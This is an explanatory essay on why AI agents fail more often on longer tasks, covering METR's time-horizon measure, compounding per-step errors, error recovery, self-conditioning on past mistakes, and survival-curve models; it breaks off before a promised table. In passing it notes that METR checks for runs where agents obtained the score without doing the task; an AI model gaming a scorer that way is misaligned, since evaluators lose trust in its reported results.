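# Reliability per step and speed as limits on AI performance in long tasks

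## What a long task is and how performance on it is measured

AI agents are language models connected to tools that let them run programs, read files and act on the results. They succeed less often as their tasks get longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The cause of this decline is disputed. Small errors may accumulate over many steps, the agent may run out of time, or long tasks may more often contain a part that it cannot do at all. Each cause calls for a different remedy and leads to a different forecast of what faster or more accurate systems will be able to do.

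Suppose a large payment program occasionally charges a customer twice, and a skilled engineer new to the program would need six hours to find and fix the fault. She reads the logs, notices that the double charges cluster around midnight, suspects a time-zone error, reproduces the fault on a test machine and changes one function. The change breaks refunds, so she resumes the search with a better idea of where to look. Suppose also that an AI agent fails when given the same program and complaint.

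The agent may have made a mistake early on, such as misreading a timestamp and blaming the wrong module, and then based all its later work on that mistake, however competent that work was. It may have run out of time because it needed thirty runs of the program's tests at ten minutes each, which takes five hours, and the deadline was four. Or the fault may appear only when two processes write to the database at the same instant, and the agent doesn't know how to catch a fault like that. In that case it would fail even with unlimited time, and it would fail again on another attempt. All three kinds of failure are more likely in a longer task, because it gives the agent more chances to make a mistake, takes more time, and has more parts, any of which may be beyond the agent's ability.

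Telling the causes apart in real failures is hard. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) labelled 63 failed runs by hand, from two models that are now outdated. Of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 involved repeating an action that had already failed and 8 involved giving up too early. Of 32 failures by o1, a later model, 2 involved repeating a failed action and 16 involved giving up too early. An agent that gives up early has not hit a deadline, so at least those failures do not look like a shortage of time. The other labels are less helpful. For example, "Incorrect mental math or reasoning", which accounted for 6 of the GPT-4 failures and 7 of the o1 failures, covers both slips that a second attempt would avoid and problems the model could not solve in any number of attempts.

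### Steps, task length and clock time

A step is one action or inference in a task, which can be right or wrong. Opening a log file is a step, and so is concluding that a timestamp is in local time. The per-step success rate is the probability that the agent gets a single step right. Recovery means noticing and repairing an error before it ruins the task, as the engineer does when she sees that refunds no longer work.

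Task length is the time a skilled human needs for a task, regardless of who or what does it. Wall-clock time is the time that passes while a person or system works on the task. If a skilled engineer takes six hours to repair a fault, the task length and the engineer's wall-clock time are both six hours. If an agent repairs the same fault in forty minutes, its wall-clock time is forty minutes, but the task length is still six hours. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it can be expected to succeed at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%.

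The measure uses human hours, although the worry about accumulating errors concerns steps. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Filan raised a related point with Rein, one of the measure's inventors. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving an easy differential equation may both take a couple of minutes for people who can do them, yet the equation seems harder. Rein replied that the measure is meant to leave out expertise and capture something closer to the number of actions a task requires. He thought that number was reasonable to track but harder to estimate. He also mentioned an exception, a task that involves finding two inputs for which a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm, gives the same output. That task takes people a long time more because of the knowledge it requires than because of the number of actions.

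Human time is therefore only a rough proxy for the number of steps. Some tasks may take people a long time because they require rare knowledge. If AI success falls as tasks get longer, the cause could be either more steps or more missing knowledge, and task length alone is not enough to determine which.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of the evidence on long tasks comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), the non-profit research organisation that produced the 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues. Its procedure starts with a set of tasks, and the paper used 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes,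 and speeding up a trading program with custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours. Every task has written instructions and an automatic scorer.

METR then times professionals on the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. For the main group of software tasks, METR recorded their screens and paid bonuses for success and speed. The task length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

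A task's measured length depends heavily on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At that ratio, the six-hour fault in the payment program would take one of that program's maintainers between 20 and 72 minutes to fix. METR's task lengths reflect the time a contractor or new hire would need.

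Many of the task lengths are also less certain than a figure in minutes suggests. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that the enlarged set METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each, and that 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Measured times are scarcest for the longest tasks, and METR (2026) had them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, on the ground that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included these attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the horizons rose by 28 to 47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. The speed of progress is therefore more certain than the horizon of any one model.

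METR then combines each model with a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its turns, and starts several independent runs of the resulting agent on each task. The 2025 paper reports about eight runs per task, and METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports six. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Afterwards, staff check whether the token limit was high enough and look for runs in which the agent obtained the score without doing the task. Each run counts as a success or a failure, so an agent that completes nine tenths of a task usually gets no credit.

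Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve for each agent, relating its chance of success to the logarithm of human time. The agent's horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, the curve crossed 50% at 59 minutes and 80% at about 15 minutes. A horizon means little without its success rate, because the same agent on the same tasks has a different horizon at each rate.

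Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises as the time a human needs increases from 2 to 30 minutes. On their analysis, extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

METR's November 2026 update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than its earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

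### What a 16-hour horizon means

A 50% horizon of 16 hours means that the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, or two working days. The most common mistake is to read the horizon as the time an agent can work on its own. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. In a later note for METR, one of the 2025 paper's main authors describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI system can replace at a 50% success rate.

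It is also a mistake to treat an agent's running time as its horizon. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight and finds a working program in the morning has learned its wall-clock time. The horizon depends on how long a person would have needed to write that program, and on how often the agent would succeed at other programs that would take a person as long. A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean that every shorter task is safe to hand over. According to the same note, some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

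The calculation does not include the agent's own speed. Two agents that solve the same tasks get the same horizon, even if one takes ten minutes and the other takes ten hours, as long as both stay within the limits of the test.

A task is long in this sense only if its parts also depend on each other. METR gives the example of a thousand separate one-hour maths problems. A person would need a thousand hours to solve them, but METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could finish them in an hour, and a wrong answer to one problem would not affect the others. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

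That dependence is why errors and speed matter so much in long tasks. A system that solves nine in ten of the separate problems still returns about 900 right answers, but in the payment program a wrong conclusion in the first hour can spoil the other five. Running more copies of an agent can shorten the wall-clock time for the thousand problems almost as much as one likes, but it helps much less with the debugging, where each step depends on the result of the last.

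### What each explanation predicts

If accumulating errors are the main cause, a small gain in the per-step success rate should help most on long tasks, because they have the most steps. Better recovery from errors would help in a similar way. Faster execution alone would only let the agent reach the same wrong answer sooner. The agent should also fail at different points on different attempts, so that one attempt at the payment fault goes wrong while checking the logs, the next goes wrong during the repair, and a third succeeds.

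Several well-known critics and analysts emphasize reliability. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed that an agent has a roughly constant risk of failing for each additional minute of task length. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan treats reliability as separate from capability because what an agent can do once is a poor guide to what it does every time. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, called the premise of METR's measure flawed because it rates problems by the hours an expert needs and then rates a system by the problems it gets right only half the time.

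If time is the limit, the work in failed runs should be correct but unfinished. Doubling the speed or extending the deadline would then raise the success rate with no improvement in accuracy or skill. Removing the deadline would eliminate this reason for failing on longer tasks. METR's results are poor evidence on this explanation because its staff check that the agents had a large enough allowance.

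The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does, only much faster. Richard Ngo also uses time as the scale, proposing to rate an AI system by the time horizon over which it outperforms most human experts at most tasks. Kwa and colleagues cite his proposal as a forerunner of their own.

If an agent fails at long tasks because it lacks certain skills, it should stop at the same place on every attempt. Making it more reliable at steps it already does well would help little, and making it faster would not help at all. Learning a single new skill, such as detecting simultaneous writes to a database, would let it routinely complete a whole group of tasks it could not do before, including short ones.

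Scattered errors and missing skills can produce the same average success rate. If an agent attempts ten two-hour tasks six times each and succeeds in 30 of the 60 runs, it may have succeeded about three times on every task, or every time on five tasks and never on the other five. Its 50% horizon is two hours in both cases. METR reports a mixture for GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

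Chance alone would not produce that. If each run on those tasks were a coin toss, all six runs would come out the same way on only about one task in 32. Some tasks of a given length are clearly much harder for the agent than others. It is less clear whether the tasks it always failed contain something it cannot do, because an agent with a 10% chance of success on each run would still fail all six runs more than half the time.

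## How errors build up over a sequence of steps

Accumulated error is the easiest of the three explanations to write as a formula. The formula depends on several assumptions that rarely all hold in practice, and the ways they fail explain much about when agents complete long tasks.

### The arithmetic of repeated steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and a single error ruins the task. It then completes two steps with probability p × p, and n steps with probability p^n. At 99% per step, the agent gets through 10 steps about 90% of the time, 100 steps about 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

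The same formula gives the number of steps n an agent can take before its success rate falls to a chosen level s. Setting p^n = s and taking logarithms gives n = ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50% success rate and 99% reliability per step, n is 0.693 divided by 0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Per-step success rate | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
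| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

From 99% upwards, each row has a tenth of the error rate of the row above it and about ten times the steps. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is almost exactly minus the error rate, so the number of steps at 50% success is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. A one-percentage-point improvement from 98% to 99% therefore halves the error rate and doubles the length from 34 steps to 69. The same improvement from 50% to 51% adds practically nothing, because the agent still fails at about the first step.

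Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argued from this, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, that the economic returns from improving models can seem to diminish when they don't. If a model's per-step success rate rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, its score on a test of short questions improves by less the second time, but the number of steps it can complete doubles both times.

### LeCun's argument about generated text

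The computer scientist Yann LeCun presented the best-known version of the argument at New York University in 2023, as a reason to abandon the current design of language models. These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time and choose each token based on all the text so far, including their own. LeCun used e for the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slide gave the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as (1−e)^n, "assuming independence of errors". He argued that better training could make e smaller but could not remove the exponential decline.

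His argument is persuasive because it uses the model's own text as history. The problem resembles a known difficulty with systems trained purely to imitate correct behaviour. The training of such a system includes few examples of recovering from mistakes, so once its own output contains a mistake, it has to continue from a kind of text that its training did not prepare it for.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, uses the formula to calculate that at an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. Yet models routinely write working programs of several thousand tokens. For a 5,000-token program to be correct half the time, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 7,200 tokens. Either errors are that rare or the premises are wrong, and the fact that the programs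 work is not enough to tell which. Miranda accepts the algebra and proposes to test the premises by checking whether a model that allows for recovery from errors fits real success rates better, but he has not yet published results. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun also acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption.

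### Constant rates, independence and necessary steps

A constant error rate is the simplest assumption to test. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave models permutation puzzles with a known minimum number of moves. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had 78% accuracy on puzzles of 10 moves, 34% on puzzles of 30, and less than 10% beyond 50. If its error rate per move had been constant, 78% at 10 moves would imply 47% at 30 and 29% at 50. Guo and colleagues fit the decline with an error rate that rises by about 0.1 percentage points per move. They inferred this slope from overall success rates rather than measuring it move by move, so some of the extra decline could come from long puzzles having harder moves throughout.

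The rate also varies with the kind of work. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had a small model, Qwen3-8B, process 400 ledger records one after another and scored several parts of each answer separately. The model had to number the records, add two integers, copy a code, and flag any record whose code had appeared before. It never misnumbered a record in 8,000 steps. Its error rate for the sums and codes stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, but its error rate for spotting duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Much of that increase arose because only late records could repeat a code from 150 or 300 steps earlier. A single per-step success rate for the agent would not show that the later steps were harder.

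In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue that tiny inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula has two parameters, the amount of noise and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on a range of long repetitive tasks, with some exceptions.

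Errors can also become less frequent per token as a text gets longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), a reply to LeCun, proposes that most tokens are nearly certain and a few key tokens carry almost all the risk. The probability of success is then (1−e_key)^k × (1−e_non)^(n−k), where n is the total number of tokens, k is the number of key tokens, and e_key and e_non are the error rates for key and other tokens. For any one length, this gives about the same result as using the average error rate, but the results differ for longer texts if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than length. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 10 key tokens with a 5% error rate each, and the rest have an error rate of 1 in 100,000. The answer is correct about 59% of the time. If an answer four times as long has only twice as many key tokens, it is correct about 34% of the time, whereas a constant average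 rate would predict 12%. The proposal assumes that key tokens grow more slowly than length, which probably holds for some kinds of text and not for others.

When errors cluster, calculating p^n from an average error rate tends to underestimate the chance of success. If any error is fatal, that chance depends only on how often the agent errs when every earlier step was right. Later errors can't change the outcome, but they still count toward the measured average. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 100 runs of 100 steps each, an average of 1% per step. If the errors fall at random, about 37 runs finish without one. If they come in bunches of ten, at least 90 do. Guo and colleagues found that an error at one step does make an error at the next more likely.

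The formula also assumes that every step must succeed, which few real tasks require. An engineer who misreads a log entry unrelated to the double charges loses only a minute. If only 20 of an agent's 100 steps affect the result, then at 99% reliability per step it succeeds 82% of the time rather than 37%. *SecondChance* (2026) tests how agents continue after an error. On AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday apps, 40 of the 84 continuations that ended in success left the original error in place. Either those errors did not affect the result, or the benchmark's scoring missed them.

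### How much recovery helps

Whether an agent can repair its errors affects the result more than any other assumption. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but repairs 90% of its errors before they do harm. Only 0.1% of steps then contain a fatal error, and the agent completes 100 steps with probability 0.999^100, about 90%. In general, if e is the error rate and r is the share of errors that the agent repairs, the probability of completing n steps is (1 − e(1−r))^n. Repairing 90% of errors therefore has the same effect as making 90% fewer. The probability of success still falls exponentially with the number of steps, and for this agent it drops to about 37% at 1,000 steps.

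That calculation assumes that some errors can't be repaired once they occur. Miranda's alternative lets the agent recover from any error. At each step, an agent that is on track goes off it with probability e, and an agent that is off track gets back on with probability r. Over a long task, the chance of being on track settles at r/(e+r). With a 1% chance of going off track and a 10% chance of recovering at each step, the agent ends up on track about 91% of the time, whether the task has a thousand steps or a million. Most long tasks contain both errors that can be repaired, such as a mistake in a draft report, and errors that can't, such as sending the wrong email to every customer.

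Models that reason in text before they answer can revise their work. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects to the exponential formula on the grounds that a model may write down a wrong answer partway through its reasoning and then correct it, so the chance of a wrong final answer can go down as well as up as the text gets longer. How often this happens in practice is an open question, but the measured rates are mostly low.

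*ReflectPO* (2026) counted errors in ordinary runs of Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use, with GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge. At least one error occurred in 79% of the runs on one benchmark and 96% on the other. The model later recovered from 18.7% of its erroneous steps. In the example above, recovering from errors at that rate would raise success over 100 steps from 37% to only about 44%.

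Complete recovery is rare in larger models too. *SecondChance* starts agents from points where an error has already happened. No model recovered completely in more than 21% of its runs in any of three environments. With a written repair plan, the best result was 34%, by GPT-6.1 Sol on simulated customer-service conversations. These figures somewhat understate the models' ability to recover, because they include 15 starting points where repair is provably impossible and 57 with no known fix. Size was a poor predictor of recovery. With a plan, Gemma 4 31B completed more recoveries than the much larger Qwen3-235B in every environment. The benchmark also measures error correction separately from complete recovery. On the customer-service tasks with a plan, Llama 3.3 70B corrected 26% of the errors but never recovered completely.

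Agents often fail to recover from an error because they don't notice it, but they also often fail after noticing it. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), agents that operate a computer through its screen took over their own failed runs some steps after the original mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised at most 44% of the errors, and no other model ever recognised more than a third. When agents recognised the error, they passed the final check 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% when they did not. They often identified the problem but did not repair the damage, or repaired only some of its consequences.

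Results for coding agents are more encouraging. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of agents that work on the command line, found that 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. Before recovery became impossible, 92% of successful runs responded to at least one sign of an error, compared with 37% of failed runs. Sorting runs by outcome exaggerates this contrast, since a run that never recovered is less likely to succeed. Much of the difference between these results and the ones above is probably due to feedback, since a command line usually prints a message when something breaks, while an app often accepts a wrong entry without warning. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, likewise reports that models do not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback. It cites an older comparison in which a weak model with 66% accuracy corrected 26.8%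 of its own errors, while a strong one with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7%. One suggested explanation is that strong models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are harder to spot. If so, models could correct a smaller share of their errors as they become more accurate, which would offset some of the benefit of greater accuracy.

### A test of execution alone

A model that fails at a long task may have chosen a bad plan or lacked some piece of knowledge. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that rules out both explanations. They gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one or more of the words, looked up their values, added them to a running total and reported the new total. The task tests only execution, because the dictionary supplies the knowledge and the words given on each turn supply the plan.

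The models in this part of the experiment had between 4 and 32 billion parameters and had to answer without reasoning first. With one word per turn, nearly all of them got the first turn right. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without any mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant 99% success rate per turn, this would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer than small ones, although the small ones already had all the knowledge the task required.

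Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, so that one early mistake would not make every later answer wrong. This score fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate. The models were almost perfect at looking up words and at adding pairs of numbers when they did each task alone, but they had trouble doing both while keeping a total.

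The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100. When the history was entirely correct, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. As the share of errors in the history rose, their accuracy fell, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, and after many wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely. Increasing the size of the model did not remove the effect.

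Reasoning before answering can stop a model's earlier errors from making later ones more likely. Qwen3 models with thinking mode switched on were as accurate on turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. The paper suggests two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get tasks right rather than to produce the likeliest continuation of the text. Removing their earlier reasoning from the context may also help, because they then work out each turn afresh. The Qwen3 models' reasoning did not refer back to their previous answers. Gemma 3 models that were only prompted to reason step by step still showed the effect.

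The other remedies were weaker. Telling Gemma 3 to recheck its total on every turn helped at first, but filled the context window sooner and led to a sharper collapse later. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a lot, but this works only because the latest total contains everything the task needs. Sinha and colleagues also had Gemma 3 12B answer each turn several times and took the majority answer, allowing as many tokens in total as step-by-step reasoning would have used. This improved results slightly, far less than the reasoning did.

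Finally, they measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the p^n formula held, GPT-5 would be making about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro one in 540. A test of short questions would barely show that difference. These are models from 2025, and the researchers ran only 20 to 50 samples of each. Because a list of numbers can be added in any order, they repeated the test with a chain of matrix multiplications, which is harder to split up, and again found that models performed poorly without reasoning.

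Later experiments suggest that reasoning does not always protect a model from its own mistakes. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers to a problem into the conversation, then asked the model to solve it again. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding, although Gemini had a thinking budget. In three small open-weight models, performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. This test is harsher than the running-total task, because the wrong answers are to the same question the model must solve. Training the small models on conversations with inserted errors improved their results under these conditions by 43 to 60% over ordinary reinforcement learning.

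Giving the model the correct number from an outside record can also stop an error from persisting. When Serval added 10 to the record number in one of Qwen3-8B's own answers, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When each later message began with the true number, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

### Steps that a model gets wrong every time

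If a history of errors harms a model's performance, one solution is to show it no history. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested this on two puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes 2^n − 1 moves. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty cell between them, and must change sides by sliding and jumping. This takes (n+1)^2 − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13. The prompt explained the optimal strategy, so this too mainly tested execution.

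Pushkin and Abbé compared three approaches: asking for the whole solution at once, restarting the model from time to time with only the current position, and making a separate call for every move. Separate calls generally worked best, as one would expect if earlier errors lead to later ones. Their serious drawback, which Pushkin and Abbé call the no-recovery bottleneck, is that later calls can't undo a mistake in copying the position. If the model drops a checker while copying out the new position, the next call receives a row with a checker missing and no sign that it was ever there.

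Voting among several answers would remove most errors if they were rare on every step. They were fairly rare in Tower of Hanoi, where the model o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any step with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, most steps had error rates near zero, but on a few "hard steps" o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time, usually because they left out or added a checker in a long row of the same colour. When most answers contain the same mistake, voting selects that mistake, and more votes make this outcome more certain.

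An average success rate hides whether errors are concentrated on particular steps. If a model always gets 194 steps right and one step wrong, its per-step success rate is 99.5%. The p^n formula predicts that it will solve a 195-step puzzle 37% of the time, but it will always fail. The hard steps also varied between models, so they reflect each model's weaknesses more than the puzzle itself.

LEAD (Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition) restores a little of the model's context. For each move, the program first samples several independent answers and accepts the move if they all agree. If they disagree, it has the model play eight moves ahead, starting from the current position and also from the one before. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then counts the remaining sequences' answers for the current move until one leads by three. Starting earlier helps because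 a step that is hard as a starting point may be easy in the middle of a sequence. On the hardest step for GPT-5.2 in the puzzle with n = 15, the model was right half the time when it started at that step and every time when it started two steps earlier.

| Model and puzzle size (n) | Separate calls | Separate calls with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
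| o4-mini, 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 always solved the puzzle at n = 14, never at 15, nearly always at 16 and never at 17. This pattern can arise if the model errs at a few particular positions that occur at some sizes but not others. Scattered errors would not produce it, because larger puzzles take more moves and success should only fall as n grows.

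The gains required many more tokens. At n = 13, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million for voting and under half a million for plain separate calls. At n = 17, GPT-5.2 repeated the same wrong answers so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to draw 70 answers for each move before accepting one, which raised token use to 43 million.

### Newer measurements

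In a newer test, reported in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute an MD5 hash through 196 tool calls, each of which needed exact numbers from earlier ones. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct, or 62%. The formula predicts 14% at 99% reliability per step, and Pai and Xian conclude that the exponential decline is not fundamental. But the 62% leaves out another 71 runs with that provider that never produced an answer. Some were abandoned tests of the set-up, but many were loops or early stops, and nearly half ended within the first 24 calls. Counting all 105 runs, the success rate is 20%, not far above the prediction. Even a 62% success rate fits the formula if each step succeeds 99.75% of the time, so the result does not refute it.

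Seven of the longer runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the calculation, and all seven failed. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from its context made the success rate collapse, which is some evidence against the idea that thinking models do well because they can't see that reasoning. The MD5 task requires a model to carry four large numbers forward exactly, so earlier reasoning may help when it contains information the model still needs.

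Published step-level figures for frontier models are less direct. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark in which several agents share a computer, reports tool errors on 0.3% to 1.6% of steps for 15 recent models. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rate, 1.6%, and averaged 26 steps per run, while Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 0.9% and averaged 11 steps. If every tool error were fatal, Astra would get through 26 steps about 66% of the time. However, these rates don't measure per-step success, because an agent may notice a failed call and repeat it, and it can carry out a bad decision without any tool error.

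*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) gives a rough measure of reliability per step, because each round of its guessing game requires one yes-or-no judgement. Five leading models answered wrongly in 0 to 3.5% of rounds, and Claude Opus 5 in 3.3 to 20.8%. With 16 candidate articles, Opus 5 made an error in five of eight games, while the other five models made none in 40. Four yes-or-no questions are enough to tell 16 articles apart, and an error rate of 20.8% per round would produce at least one error in 61% of four-round games. Compounding could therefore account for Opus 5's result, though eight games are too few to say much about the model.

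### From artificial tasks to open-ended work

Artificial tasks are useful because the experimenter knows the right answer at every step, and so can give a model a history containing exactly 25% errors. An experimenter couldn't do this with an agent repairing a payment program, because people would disagree about which of its decisions were errors. The controlled experiments show that models can fail at long tasks they know how to do, that past errors can cause new ones, and that errors may be concentrated in a few places. They provide much less evidence about how large these effects are in other tasks.

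Some features of the tests make models look worse than they would in ordinary use. Pushkin and Abbé did not allow tools, although other researchers had found that models that fail such puzzles can write a short program to solve them. On Guo and colleagues' permutation puzzles, models scored 76 to 94% with tools and 17 to 42% without. Real work also tends to allow more than one correct approach, and a failed test or an error message gives the agent a reason to check its earlier steps.

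In other respects, the artificial tasks are easier than real ones, because they supply the plan and every step is equally clear. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how errors tend to spread in longer workflows with data and code. An agent leaves a filter out of a database query, saves the resulting table, and treats it as correct from then on. Its later work is internally consistent but wrong, and as the material grows, the agent increasingly patches local problems instead of rechecking its assumptions. Sinha and colleagues looked for something like self-conditioning in failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimated that it played a part in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on a set of simulated household tasks. They acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective, and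 they describe success on their own task as necessary but not sufficient for success on long real ones.

It is often unclear how many steps an open-ended task has, so Ord's constant-hazard model applies the same arithmetic to the minutes a human takes to do the task, which researchers can measure.

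## What the fall in success with task length says about its cause

As tasks get longer, an agent's success rate might fall steadily towards zero, or it might fall at first and then level off. Agents that fail for quite different reasons can produce the same curve, so its shape is weaker evidence of the cause than Ord and others hoped when they tried to infer the cause from METR's data. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative about why agents fail.

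### Three curves for the same decline

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. The term comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or machines run. Let S(t) be an agent's chance of succeeding at a task that takes a skilled human t minutes. The hazard rate is h(t) = −S′(t)/S(t), the rate at which S falls at length t as a fraction of S(t). If an agent succeeds at 80% of 60-minute tasks and 79.2% of 61-minute tasks, its hazard rate at that length is about 1% per minute.

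The simplest possibility is a hazard rate that is the same at every length, and Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed it as the default assumption. Success then falls exponentially:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Here T is the 50% time horizon. Ord compares it to the half-life of a radioactive substance, because each additional T of task length halves the chance of success. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the success rate, so an agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

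This is the p^n formula with human minutes in place of steps, but it doesn't require a task to divide into equal steps. It assumes only that a 60-minute task carries the same risk of failure as six 10-minute tasks in a row, or as a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute tasks. It also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't be relied on to complete a two-day task. If the agent has a 50% chance of getting through each day's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both days.

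The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying when machine parts wear out, adds a second parameter:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^κ)

The shape parameter κ determines how the hazard rate changes with task length. At κ = 1 the hazard rate is constant and the curve is exponential. Above 1 the hazard rate rises, as it does for an ageing car part, and below 1 it falls. At κ = 0.6, for example, each doubling of task length lowers the hazard rate by about 24%.

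METR uses a third curve, the logistic. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success falls by a fixed amount β each time the task length doubles:

ln(S/(1−S)) = α − β log₂(t)

The constant α reflects how capable the agent is. The same curve can be written as S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T)^b), where T is the 50% horizon and b is β divided by ln 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15, which makes b almost exactly 1. Its curve is therefore close to 1/(1 + t/59), which has a hazard rate of 1/(59 + t) per minute. That rate is 1 in 59 for the very shortest tasks and half that for tasks of 59 minutes. METR's curve for this model thus already had a falling hazard rate, although METR did not describe it that way.

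For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the three curves give these success rates:

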